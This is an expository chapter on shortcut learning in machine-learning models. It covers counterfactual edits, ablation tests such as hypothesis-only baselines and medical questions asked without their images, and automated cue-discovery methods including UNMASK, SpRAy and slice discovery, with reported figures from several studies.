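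These edits can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified. Revising a film review to reverse its label leaves the film's genre unchanged. If horror films had mostly negative reviews in the training data, a model that relies on genre is likely to misclassify a negative horror review that has been revised to be positive. Similarly, in the scans with printed tags, removing the shadow and leaving the tag would expose the predictor that follows the tag, even if the tester had never noticed the tag. The result would not identify the tag as the cause, though. UNMASK, a method covered in a later section, searches for unidentified cues.

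People also make this kind of edit in very different ways. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and compared which words they replaced or inserted. The overlap averaged about 25% and was lower for longer reviews. Some workers replaced adjectives, while others added sarcasm or changed the star rating. A model may therefore pass on one worker's version of a review and fail on another's. Gardner and colleagues treat only failures as conclusive, since nobody can label every possible variation of an example.

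### When an edit damages the genuine evidence

All of these tests depend on edits that change the cue and leave the genuine evidence intact. If an edit also damages that evidence, the score can fall even though the predictor uses no shortcut. For example, someone who blurs the corner of a scan to remove the tag might also blur part of the shadow. A predictor that relied on the shadow would then change some of its answers, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had relied on the tag.

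Chen and Besenk measured how large this effect can be in text. They tested four small language models, each fine-tuned to classify film reviews, news stories and reports from users of software projects. They first estimated how much each word influenced the prediction. Occlusion, the method that worked best, masks one word at a time and records how far the predicted probability falls. They then edited the text by deleting the most influential word, having a larger language model replace it with a weaker word, or inserting misleading words from examples the tested model got wrong. They compared all 20 combinations of four ways to choose the word and five ways to edit.

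Two automatic checks follow. In the first, a separate model estimates the probability that each version implies the other, and the lower of the two estimates must be above 0.08. The second rejects text that has become unnatural, judged by a rise of more than about 35% in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text.

The checks removed most of the apparent failures. Deleting the most influential word from film reviews changed the answer of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, in 17.57% of cases. Only 1.71% of the edits changed the answer and passed both checks. The most influential word in a review is often one like "superb" or "boring", so deleting it removes evidence the model should use. Edits written by the larger language model produced verified failures in 3.70% of cases on average, about 2.3 times the rate for mechanical deletions and insertions.

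Even the verified failures include some bad edits. People reviewed 189 edits that had passed the check on meaning and judged that 179 kept the correct label, so about 5% did not. About 81% of the edits that weakened a word passed both checks. If 5% of those changed the correct label, a faultless classifier could produce verified failures on about 4% of all the edits that weakened a word. The measured average rate of verified failures was 4.63%. The 4% estimate is rough because the 189 edits came from several methods, but it suggests that bad edits could account for many of the failures. Chen and Besenk treat verified failures as candidates rather than confirmed errors. One of their sample edits turns "a fresh perspective" into "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". It meets both thresholds, yet many readers would no longer call the sentence positive.

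Individual cases can be more convincing than the totals. Deleting "(AFP)", the initials of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the topic that a model assigned to it. The agency's name is clearly a spurious cue. Chen and Besenk also found that models relied on the word "bug" to recognise bug reports, even when the rest of the text described an error. It is less clear that this cue is spurious, because a user who writes "bug" is giving real evidence about the kind of report.

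### Edits for detectors of synthetic speech

A better solution than filtering bad edits is to edit a part of the input that contains no genuine evidence. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, did this for detectors that decide whether a recording contains real or synthetic speech. They say that a detector depends on a shortcut only if two conditions hold. Let C be the suspected cue, S the label, Z the traces that speech synthesis leaves in the sound, and H the detector's internal representation of the recording. The conditions are:

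- C and S are statistically related in the training data.
- H still depends on C when Z is held fixed.

Researchers can check the first condition without running the detector. Rubio and colleagues measured eleven acoustic properties of each recording and compared their distributions in real and synthetic speech. In the training data from a 2019 public challenge, the amount of silence or background sound around the speech differed greatly between real and synthetic recordings. The difference was smaller in the 2021 evaluation data and almost absent in the evaluation data from a later challenge, whose organisers had trimmed the silence and background sound.

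For the second condition, they edited recordings and checked whether performance changed. They reasoned that synthesis leaves traces mostly in the speech, so adding silence before or after the speech should change the cue but not the traces. Filtering out some frequencies or adding noise over the speech could hide the traces, so a drop in performance after those edits could mean either that the model relied on the cue or that the edit hid the traces.

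The table compares the detection costs of two detectors with the same design, both trained on the 2019 data. A lower cost means a better detector. One detector's training recordings had added distortion, while the other's had a wider range of alterations, including trimmed silences. The costs after each edit are approximate because they come from the published relative changes and rounded starting costs.

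| Edit to real and synthetic recordings | Trained without trimming | Trained with trimming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.203 |
| 4 seconds of silence at the start | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 4 seconds of silence at the end | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Frequencies below 2 kHz removed | 0.14 | 1.83 |

Adding silence greatly increased the cost for the detector trained without trimming and slightly reduced it for the other. The increase was nearly the same when Rubio and colleagues added silence only to synthetic recordings, so most of the new errors were synthetic recordings that passed as real. Removing the low frequencies harmed both detectors, but the one trained with trimming far more in absolute terms. Rubio and colleagues conclude that this edit removed genuine evidence. That is plausible, but harm to both detectors does not prove it, because both could rely on the same shortcut in the low frequencies.

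The silence edits also have weaknesses. Four seconds is far longer than the silences in the training data, so a detector might react to an unfamiliar input rather than to the silence itself. The detectors also take only about four seconds of sound, so adding silence at the start removes most of the speech if the software then shortens the recording. Silence added at the end cannot push out any speech, yet it still raised the cost from 0.004 to about 0.18, so that result is better evidence for a shortcut.

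Relative changes can also mislead when the starting costs differ. Rubio and colleagues report that adding four seconds of noise before synthetic speech increased the first detector's cost by a factor of more than 60 on the 2019 data, but by only 67% on the 2021 data. The absolute increases were about 0.26 and 0.20. The relative increase was much smaller on the 2021 data mainly because the detector already did badly on the unedited recordings.

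More training data did not remove the shortcut. Rubio and colleagues trained another detector on untrimmed recordings from the 2019 data and the later challenge, whose training recordings still had the telltale silences. Putting noise before the synthetic speech raised this detector's cost from 0.006 to about 0.12.

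## Taking away the evidence the task requires

Rubio and colleagues added silence around the speech so that the traces of synthesis would stay intact. An ablation test can instead remove the evidence the task requires. If a predictor still beats chance afterwards, it must be using another part of the input or a memory of the example from training.

If a tester erased the shadow from every scan at the first hospital in the earlier example, the predictor that relies on the shadow would classify every patient as healthy and score 50%, while the one that relies on the tag would still score 95%.

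The score that counts as chance depends on the labels. With five equally likely options it is 20%. If 70% of patients are healthy, a predictor that always answers "healthy" scores 70% without looking at anything, so the score to beat is the share of the most common label. For multiple-choice questions, a simple formula shows how far a score is above guessing. If a predictor knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among m options on the rest, its accuracy is

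a = k + (1 − k)/m, so k = (a − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m).

A score of 60% with five options gives k = 50%. Real predictors don't divide questions so neatly into known and unknown, but k is easier to interpret than the raw score.

### Classifiers that read only the second sentence

The best-known early ablations concerned sentence inference. Each example in SNLI, a Stanford dataset, consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The predictor has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The three answers are about equally common, and the predictor should not be able to tell which is right from the hypothesis alone.

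In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only baseline, a simple text classifier trained on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67% of SNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, and on about 53% of MNLI, the dataset used to train the models that failed on HANS. That year, Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only baselines on ten datasets, and on several of them the baseline was more accurate than always predicting the most common label.

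The clues came from how people produced the data. Online workers saw the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. To contradict a caption about people doing something, many wrote that nobody was there or that the people were sleeping, so "nobody" and "sleeping" came to predict contradiction. True sentences were often vaguer than the caption, with "animal" in place of "dog".

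Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into examples their classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 86.5% on the whole test set and 72.7% on the examples the classifier got wrong. Clues in the hypotheses evidently helped this model, but it must also have used the premises, because 72.7% is still far above chance. Ambiguous and mislabelled examples may also explain some of the drop, since they are probably more common among the examples a simple classifier gets wrong.

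A dataset can contain misleading patterns even if a hypothesis-only baseline scores no better than chance on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber pointed out in 2019 that such a pattern can be spread over both parts of the input. The rule about shared words, which HANS tests, is one example, because counting the words two sentences share requires reading both.

### Testing the dataset and testing the model

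The classifier that scored 67% never saw a premise, even in training, so its score describes SNLI and not any model that reads both sentences. Write an input as (e, r), where e is the evidence the task requires and r is everything else. The highest accuracy that anyone can reach from r alone is

B = E[max P(y | r)],

where the maximum is over the possible answers y. The held-out score of a classifier trained on r alone gives a lower bound on B, apart from sampling error. If B is high, a good score on the dataset is weak evidence that a model uses e. It doesn't follow that a model trained on complete inputs ignores e.

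To learn about a particular model, the tester removes e from the finished model's inputs only at test time. The model may then fail because the input is unlike its training data, for example if few training inputs lacked an image. If the model keeps its score, it can answer without e, but it may still use e when e is available, just as a doctor who could guess the diagnosis from the referral letter may still look at the X-ray.

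Questions about pictures have the same weakness as sentence pairs. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues reported that "yes" was the right answer to 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a" in a popular dataset. They made a new version by pairing each question's picture with a similar one for which the answer was different. These pairs are matched sets, and a model that ignores the pictures cannot get both halves of a pair right.

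### Medical questions without their images

In September 2025, a team at Microsoft Research released a preprint that applied several stress tests to GPT-5 and other leading models of the time. The team used 1,141 questions from the medical journal JAMA and 743 from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Each question came with at least one image, and the team asked it first with the images and then with the text alone. The table gives the reported accuracies.

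| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| o3 | 84.8% | 82.7% | 80.9% | 67.0% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 37.3% |

Every model except GPT-4o lost between 2 and 10 points on JAMA and between 9 and 15 on NEJM. The same models were tested on both benchmarks, so the difference must come from the questions. Three clinicians also rated each benchmark on ten scales, one of which was whether a person could answer without looking at the image. They agreed closely on that scale (Fleiss' κ = 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), rating JAMA as mostly solvable from the text and NEJM as visually demanding.

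A model that diagnoses a patient from text describing their history and test results is using real evidence rather than taking a shortcut. The small losses on JAMA are therefore little reason to fault the models, but they do mean that a high JAMA score is poor evidence that a model can read medical images.

For a stricter test, the team hand-picked 175 NEJM questions that they judged impossible to answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing gives 20% on average. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. Without the image, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1%, o3 37.7% and o4-mini 33.7%. The standard deviation for guessing on 175 questions is about three points, so luck cannot explain these results. By the formula above, GPT-5 did as well without the image as someone who knows 22% of the answers and guesses the rest.

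### Where the remaining accuracy could come from

The preprint attributes the excess over 20% to shortcuts in the text. Other explanations are possible, and some of them are harmless.

Guessing yields 20% only if all five options look equally plausible. Medical knowledge may allow a model to rule out two of them because they are rare diseases or don't fit the patient's age. If it did this every time and guessed among the other three, it would score 33%. Doctors use the same kind of prior knowledge, and using it is a fault only if the model presents the result as a reading of the image.

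The screening may also have let through some questions that the text does answer. If GPT-5 got all of those right and guessed the rest, about 39 of the 175 questions would have to be answerable from the text to explain its whole excess over chance. If it got 80% of them right, about 52 would. Some screening errors are likely, but 39 or more would be a lot.

Or the models' training data may have included the questions, since journals publish such questions with their answers. A tester could check this with questions written after the models' training cutoff.

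When the team shuffled the order of the options, GPT-5's text-only score fell from 37.7% to 32.0% and o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%, while o4-mini's stayed at 33.7%. Shuffling removes any benefit a model gets from having memorised the letter of the right answer. GPT-5 lost a net ten questions out of 175, so position explains at most part of its excess. A later section examines whether drops of this size exceed noise.

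The other test replaced the wrong options, or distractors, with new ones, starting with one and ending with all four. The right answer stayed on the list throughout. GPT-5's results were:

| Wrong options replaced | Text only | With image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

With all four wrong options replaced, the other models also scored within three points of chance without the image, apart from GPT-4o, which mostly refused to answer. If GPT-5 had remembered the name of the right disease, or if the text of the question had clearly pointed to it, GPT-5 should have kept choosing that disease from the new list. Its text-only success seems to have depended on the original wrong options. These may have been less likely diagnoses than the right one, or carried traces of how the questions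 were written, as the hypotheses in SNLI did. GPT-5 might also have memorized the complete questions but failed to recognize them once most of the options changed, so the test doesn't fully rule out leaked questions.

The preprint describes the new options as plausible alternatives, but GPT-5's rise to 90.9% with the image suggests that they were easy to rule out by sight. The rise may only mean that the questions had become easier for anyone who looked at the images, so it is not evidence that GPT-5 looked at them more carefully.

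The team also replaced one wrong option with the word "unknown", which was arguably the honest answer with the image missing. Choosing it would have lowered a model's accuracy, but text-only accuracy rose to 42.9% for GPT-5, 45.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42.3% for o4-mini. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by about one point, to 4.6%, and only o3's fell, to 34.3%. The three models with larger gains apparently treated "unknown" as one more option to eliminate. Eliminating one of five options would raise the accuracy of pure guessing by five points, which is close to GPT-5's gain.

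### Swapping the image for one that fits another answer

A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. To test this, the team took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. Accuracy fell from 83.3% on the original questions to 51.7% on the altered ones for GPT-5, from 80.8% to 47.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 76.7% to 52.5% for o3, and from 71.7% to 37.5% for o4-mini. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

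The preprint takes the drops as a sign that the models had learned to associate particular images with answers instead of interpreting what they saw. But the same figures show that GPT-5 often did respond to the image. Whenever it got a question right both times, it had changed its answer to fit the new picture. The two scores add up to 135%, so it must have done this on at least 35% of the questions.

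The other answers are harder to interpret. If the text describes symptoms, they are still the original patient's, and the new image contradicts them. A careful doctor might also hesitate in that case. Knowing how often a wrong answer was the original right answer would separate models that rely on the text or on memory from models that misread the new image.

### Refusals, explanations and a combined score

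On the 175 questions that needed an image, GPT-4o scored 46.3% with the image and 3.4% without it. The second score is far below chance because GPT-4o often declined to answer when the image was missing, and the team counted refusals as errors. Declining is the right behaviour for a medical model in that situation. If GPT-4o's answers without the image were guesses with a 20% chance of being right, it answered about 17% of the questions. If they were as accurate as GPT-5's, it answered about 9%.

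Refusals may also account for much of GPT-4o's 30-point drop on the full NEJM set. GPT-4o may refuse more often than GPT-5, which could make it look more reliant on images if only accuracy is reported. An ablation test should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

The preprint also combines five tests into a single robustness score, the average of 1 − fᵢ, where fᵢ measures how badly a model did on test i. For the first test, f is the average loss of accuracy when the image is removed, weighted by the number of questions. For GPT-5 this is

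(1,141 × 3.68 + 743 × 13.33)/1,884 ≈ 7.5 points, or 0.075.

For GPT-4o it is 0.123. A model that never used the image would lose no accuracy and get a perfect score on this test. The second test penalises the opposite behaviour, accuracy that stays above chance when the image is removed, so the separate results are more useful than their average.

A model's written explanation can't replace an ablation, because a description of an image is not evidence that the image determined the answer. When the team read the models' reasoning, they found correct answers supported by wrong logic, including descriptions of features that were not in the image. In other cases, a model misread the image at the start and its later reasoning reinforced the mistake.

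### Adding text instead of removing images

Another test starts from the image and adds text step by step. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two open models on 1,014 medical cases, with and without text descriptions. The models became more accurate as they received more informative text, and text drove most of their predictions about the images. The text did not improve people's accuracy at interpreting the images.

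The comparison with people makes it less likely that the models gained from the text because the images were impossible to interpret on their own. If that were the reason, people should have gained from the text too. But people may have already recognised what they needed in the image, while the models, which were worse at seeing, had more to gain from reading. In that case, the models were making sensible use of the text.

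Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the study under the same title in *Nature Communications*. The preprint's abstract describes the reliance on text as working "for better and worse". Whether it helps depends on what the hospital wants from the model. Using the patient's history is useful if the hospital wants help with a diagnosis. But if it wants an independent reading of an X-ray, a model that mostly repeats what the referring doctor suspected is a problem, because it is likely to repeat the doctor's mistakes as well.

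A model that ignores images can also pass an invariance test on reworded questions by giving its usual answer to that kind of question. Running the same rewordings without the image helps expose this.

### Removing the right answer from the list

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a study in *JAMA Network Open*, removed the correct option and left the evidence in place. It took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of text-based medical exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". It kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. In one example, the original answer was "Reassurance". A model that infers from the case that the patient needs only reassurance should reject the remaining options and choose "None of the other answers", while a model that picks the option most strongly associated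 with the words in the question will tend to pick a wrong one.

The study tested six models on both versions, prompting them to reason step by step. All six did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, dropped the least, by about 9 percentage points, and Llama-3.3-70B dropped the most, by about 38.

The altered questions are harder for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. A candidate can answer an ordinary exam question by picking the best option without being sure about any of them, but choosing "None of the other answers" requires confidence that every other option is wrong. Doctors might also lose some accuracy on these questions, and only their results on the same 68 could show how much of the models' loss is due to the added difficulty. The large gap between the six models is more informative because they all answered the same harder questions, but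 it could reflect differences in how well they handle an unusual option as much as differences in medical reasoning.

### Prompts that mention an image nobody attached

An image can also go missing by accident, for example when software fails to attach the file. Siddharth Vohra has tested how newer models respond. The available account of his latest paper, Distractify's *Siddharth Vohra*, reads like a promotional profile, so its figures deserve some caution. In 3,000 calls to five commercially hosted models, the prompt stated that a medical image was attached when there was none, and the models filled in a diagnosis in 617 of them (20.6%). When the prompt stated that there was no image, none of 19,350 calls produced a diagnosis.

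If these figures are right, the prompt's wording largely determines whether a model answers without the evidence it needs. This complicates every ablation test on a language model. A tester who deletes the image but leaves "the image below" in the question may measure how readily the model accepts a false statement, as well as what it can infer from the remaining text. Testers should try both wordings and report which one produced each result.

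The format of the answers made the problem hard to notice. All 3,000 responses had the structure that the software required. Of the 617 responses that gave a diagnosis, 114 also stated in another field that diagnosis was impossible, but a program that extracted only the diagnosis would have missed that warning.

Vohra also changed single words in the patient's description while the image was missing. In one comparison, Distractify reports, GPT-5.4 most often diagnosed a collapsed lung for a white man, in 54 of 100 calls. Changing only "white" to "Black" made sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the most frequent diagnosis, in 77 of 100 calls. This is one of 288 comparisons, and Distractify probably chose it because it is striking. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, so the association has some basis in medicine. But the prompt asked about a chest X-ray that was not attached,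 and the model's most frequent diagnosis changed with one word about the patient's race.

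## Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

Most of the tests in earlier sections require the tester to name a possible shortcut first, such as surgical ink, silence or shared words. Other methods search for possible shortcuts automatically. Their results can be evidence that a cue correlates with the label in the data, or that a trained model uses the cue. A cue is a shortcut only if the model uses it, and a tester has to run the model to find out.

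Negation in MNLI, the sentence-inference dataset, shows the difference. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) counted how often the second sentence of a pair contains a word from a list that includes "never", "no" and "not". In a sample with equal numbers of the three labels, 53% of the pairs with such a word were contradictions, and their other figures imply about 28% of the remaining pairs were. The odds ratio was 2.86, meaning that the odds of a contradiction were nearly three times as high with such a word as without one.

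The odds ratio of 2.86 describes how people wrote the sentences. A model trained on them may have learned to answer "contradiction" whenever a negation appears, or to compare the meanings of the two sentences. The ratio would be the same either way, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as a reason to test the model, not as a finding about it.

### How UNMASK proposes and filters cues

UNMASK is also the name of their method, which they published in August 2026 and applied to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI. It has five steps:

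1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each one as a rule, a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example.
2. The software merges duplicates, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description. GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. On MNLI, this step reduced 625 candidates to 172.
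3. Statistical tests keep the rules that correlate with a label.
4. A screen looks at the model's answers on examples where the cue contradicts the correct label.
5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the cue, and a paired test measures how the model's predictions change.

In the third step, UNMASK sorts examples into a two-by-two table by whether the rule returns true and whether the example has a given label. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if the rule and the label were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 tests, so up to about 26 could pass at the usual 5% level by chance.

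The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is meant to keep these false discoveries to no more than about 5% of the accepted results on average. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k results. A rule must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass again on the 30% of examples that UNMASK holds back. The software then ranks the remaining rules by odds ratio, how many examples of the label they cover, and how well they predict it, and keeps the top ten.

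The fourth step is the first to involve the model. Suppose the second sentence of a pair contains "never", but the right answer is that the first sentence leaves open whether the second is true. A model that relies on negation will answer "contradiction" more often on such pairs than on pairs without a negation. All ten rules passed this screen for both models, so it filtered out nothing on MNLI. Passing would not prove that a model relies on the rule, because the screen compares different sentences.

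### Removing the cue and measuring the change

In the fifth step, GPT-4o has to remove the cue without changing the relation between the two sentences. The rule itself checks that the cue is gone. Qwen3-32B then works out the label of the edited pair without seeing the original label, and UNMASK rejects the edit if the two differ. For each accepted edit, the change in the model's probability for the label associated with the cue is

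Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair).

UNMASK confirms a cue if the average Δp is below −0.03 and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. It confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same results in all three training runs of each model. The table shows five of the ten cues.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change, points | BERT | RoBERTa |
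|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Left open | 3.26 | −11.1 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
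| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Both models learned from the same dataset, so each cue has the same odds ratio for both. Yet RoBERTa's average change was less than three points for three of the cues that UNMASK confirmed for BERT. The odds ratio is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. Negation had the lowest odds ratio of the ten cues, yet UNMASK confirmed it for both models, though that result applies to the whole list of negation words, not to "never" on its own.

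The cue with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models, but UNMASK had only 27 edited pairs to test it on. Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's power at 0.34, so it would miss a real effect of the observed size about two times in three. Power would be even lower at the stricter threshold of 0.01. They think the models really don't use this cue, but a drop of 7.4 points on so few pairs leaves the question open.

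Bad edits could explain part of the confirmed effects. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted MNLI edits and judged that five no longer clearly had the original label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If the label changed in 10% of the edits, even a perfect model's average probability for the old label would fall by up to 10 points, about as much as most of the drops in the table. Two results make this explanation less likely. Both models received the same edits, but RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed for three of the cues. The HANS sentences had also already shown, without these edits, that BERT relies on shared words.

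The edits also seldom isolate one cue. In one example, the second sentence claims that no temples in Nepal take the pagoda form because no one knows the style. GPT-4o replaced the negations with "cannot" and "unknown", which removed four of the ten cues at once. Each of the four then gets credit for the whole effect, so Ravuru and Srivastava describe Δp as an upper limit on what a single cue contributes. An effect can also come out too small. In the same example, the rule counts the negation as removed because "cannot" is missing from the list of negation words, although the sentence still contains a negation.

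### Sentiment words, insults and the word "spurious"

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two collections of film reviews, with one BERT model for each. It found ten rules per collection, with average odds ratios of about 5. One rule, for example, checks for "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". Five rules in one collection and eight in the other had enough examples for the final test, and UNMASK confirmed none of them. The average changes were 0.3 and 0.7 points.

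They expected this result because sentiment words express what the model has to judge. The models presumably do use such words, but an edit that removes "superb" and keeps the review positive has to leave or add other praise, and the prediction stays the same. The result shows that the models do not depend on those particular words. However, it comes from one training run, and changing a few words in a full-length review might have little effect regardless of what the model relied on.

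The result was the opposite on a dataset of online comments, where models have to recognise toxic ones. UNMASK confirmed all ten rules for both BERT and RoBERTa. The largest effect, a drop of about 67 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. UNMASK can establish that a model depends on a cue, but a person still has to decide whether the cue is spurious. That decision is easier for another confirmed rule, which checks for the names of religions, because naming a religion does not in itself make a comment toxic.

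Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the data-analysis steps on RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. Among other rules, they found that answers containing the names of the Hogwarts houses from Harry Potter were preferred more often (odds ratio 3.6), which they attribute to noise in the data on one topic. Because they didn't test a model, none of these correlations is evidence about what a model uses.

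### SpRAy and clusters of heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, starts from the model's predictions instead of from patterns in the data. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, begin by making a heatmap for each image, which shows how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output. If neuron j has relevance R_j, and neuron i in the layer before contributed z_ij to it, then neuron i receives

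R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j,

where k runs over all the neurons that feed into j. Each neuron thus passes its relevance back in proportion to what it received, and the values for all the pixels add up to the output score.

A person inspecting these heatmaps one by one may miss the cue, because not every image contains it and most of the heatmaps may look reasonable. SpRAy therefore shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. Delzer and Bender describe a version in which the similarity of heatmaps h and h′ is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how close two heatmaps must be to count as similar. The software uses these similarities to connect the heatmaps in a network, then computes a matrix from the network and finds its eigenvalues. If the heatmaps fall into, say, four well-separated groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly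 larger. A person then works out what the heatmaps in each group have in common.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The heatmaps for "horse" formed four clusters. In one, the heatmaps highlighted horses and riders, and in another, hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, they highlighted a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. One of these two clusters held upright pictures and the other held wide ones.

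A heatmap only suggests what the model uses, so the researchers tested the tag's effect by editing pictures. Cutting it out of horse pictures made the classifier much less confident. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network with similar accuracy gave almost the same output for horse pictures with and without the tag.

That network also relied on the padding around aeroplane images. It accepts only square images, so software pads the borders of other pictures, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy found an unusual cluster of heatmaps that highlighted this padding, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

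SpRAy works less well when cues overlap. Colour and shape, for example, occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap of the image may not show which mattered. Delzer and Bender note that heatmaps from deeper network layers can help, because those layers represent such features more separately. In their experiments, SpRAy still performed poorly with complex features and very small groups.

### Failing subgroups and fragile training images

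Other methods search for groups of examples, often called slices, on which the model does badly. Achara and colleagues distinguish methods that use the model's errors and the correct labels, those that use recorded information about each example, and those that divide up the model's internal representations without labels. A typical method turns every image into a list of numbers, clusters the lists, and reports clusters with unusually many errors. Domino (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022) also describes each failing group in words.

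A failing group is a weaker result than a confirmed cue. Its examples may be blurred, mislabelled or difficult, and Achara and colleagues point out that the group does not show which features the model used. A search based on errors also works only if the data contains those errors. In the earlier example where the tag duplicates the shadow, a model makes the same mistakes whichever one it follows, so no way of grouping those mistakes could expose the tag.

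In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looks for training images that are exceptions to a shortcut. By the end of training, a large network often classifies nearly all training images correctly, so its errors no longer separate the images that fit the shortcut from those that don't. Kumar suggests that the network handles the images that fit with one shared rule but has to memorise the exceptions individually, which makes its answers on them easier to change. The method blurs every training image by a fixed amount and flags those for which the answer changes. It runs the model twice per image, once on the original and once on the blurred version, and needs no group labels.

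Kumar tested this on Waterbirds, the artificial pictures of birds on land or water. The blur changed the model's answer for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% and 3.5% of the two groups with matching backgrounds. The test flagged 169 of the 240 mismatched pictures and 293 matching ones, so most flagged pictures were false alarms.

Retraining with equal weight on flagged and unflagged pictures of each kind of bird raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true group labels instead of the flags raised it to 85.8%, so the flags achieved about four fifths of that gain. The result comes from one dataset, one random seed and one strength of blur.

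Waterbirds may also suit this test unusually well. The blur removes much of the genuine evidence, such as fine feather detail, but preserves the broad areas of colour that make up the background cue. If the shortcut were a small printed tag, the blur could erase the tag and change the model's answers on the ordinary images instead. Even when the method flags the right images, a person still has to work out what they have in common.

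### Descriptions of sounds and maps of image regions

Some methods describe the suspected cue directly. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) silence different parts of a recording to find which tenth-of-a-second segments most affect a classifier's answer. They keep only the most important 10%, and six audio-language models describe what remains. For each class, a text model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into a few recurring concepts. A concept counts only if it comes from at least three of the six audio models.

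To test the method, they chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target recordings that contained the accompanying sound and one on target recordings without it. They then tested the classifiers on recordings with and without the accompanying sound, and found that four of the five trained with it had learned the shortcut. The largest drop was for liquids paired with female speech, where average recall fell from 0.85 to 0.58 without the speech. A classifier that never detected liquids would score 0.5. The fifth pair, dogs with a ticking clock, showed no drop and served as a control.

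The method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts, as "Laughter", "Male Speech" and "Speaking". For the fourth, wind accompanying birds, it produced only "Continuous Sound", so a person would have to listen to the recordings to find out more. It raised no false alarms about the chosen cues, since no clock appeared for the dog classifier and none of the accompanying sounds appeared for classifiers trained without them.

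But it did produce other odd concepts. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, four of the six audio models produced "Beep" and only three produced "Applause". Bolaños and colleagues think the beeps were snatches of music that the method had cut short, and suggest that such concepts could point to further shortcuts. They did not test whether the classifier used the music, so "Beep" could equally be a false alarm.

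Achara and colleagues map the parts of an image that contribute to a shortcut. Their method needs a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, and three models: the model under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one that predicts the attribute. The software makes a heatmap for each model, divides it into a grid and ranks the squares. It then subtracts whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain from the other two rankings. Squares where the remainders agree are likely places for a shortcut. A similar comparison, with the balanced and attribute models swapped, locates the evidence for the task.

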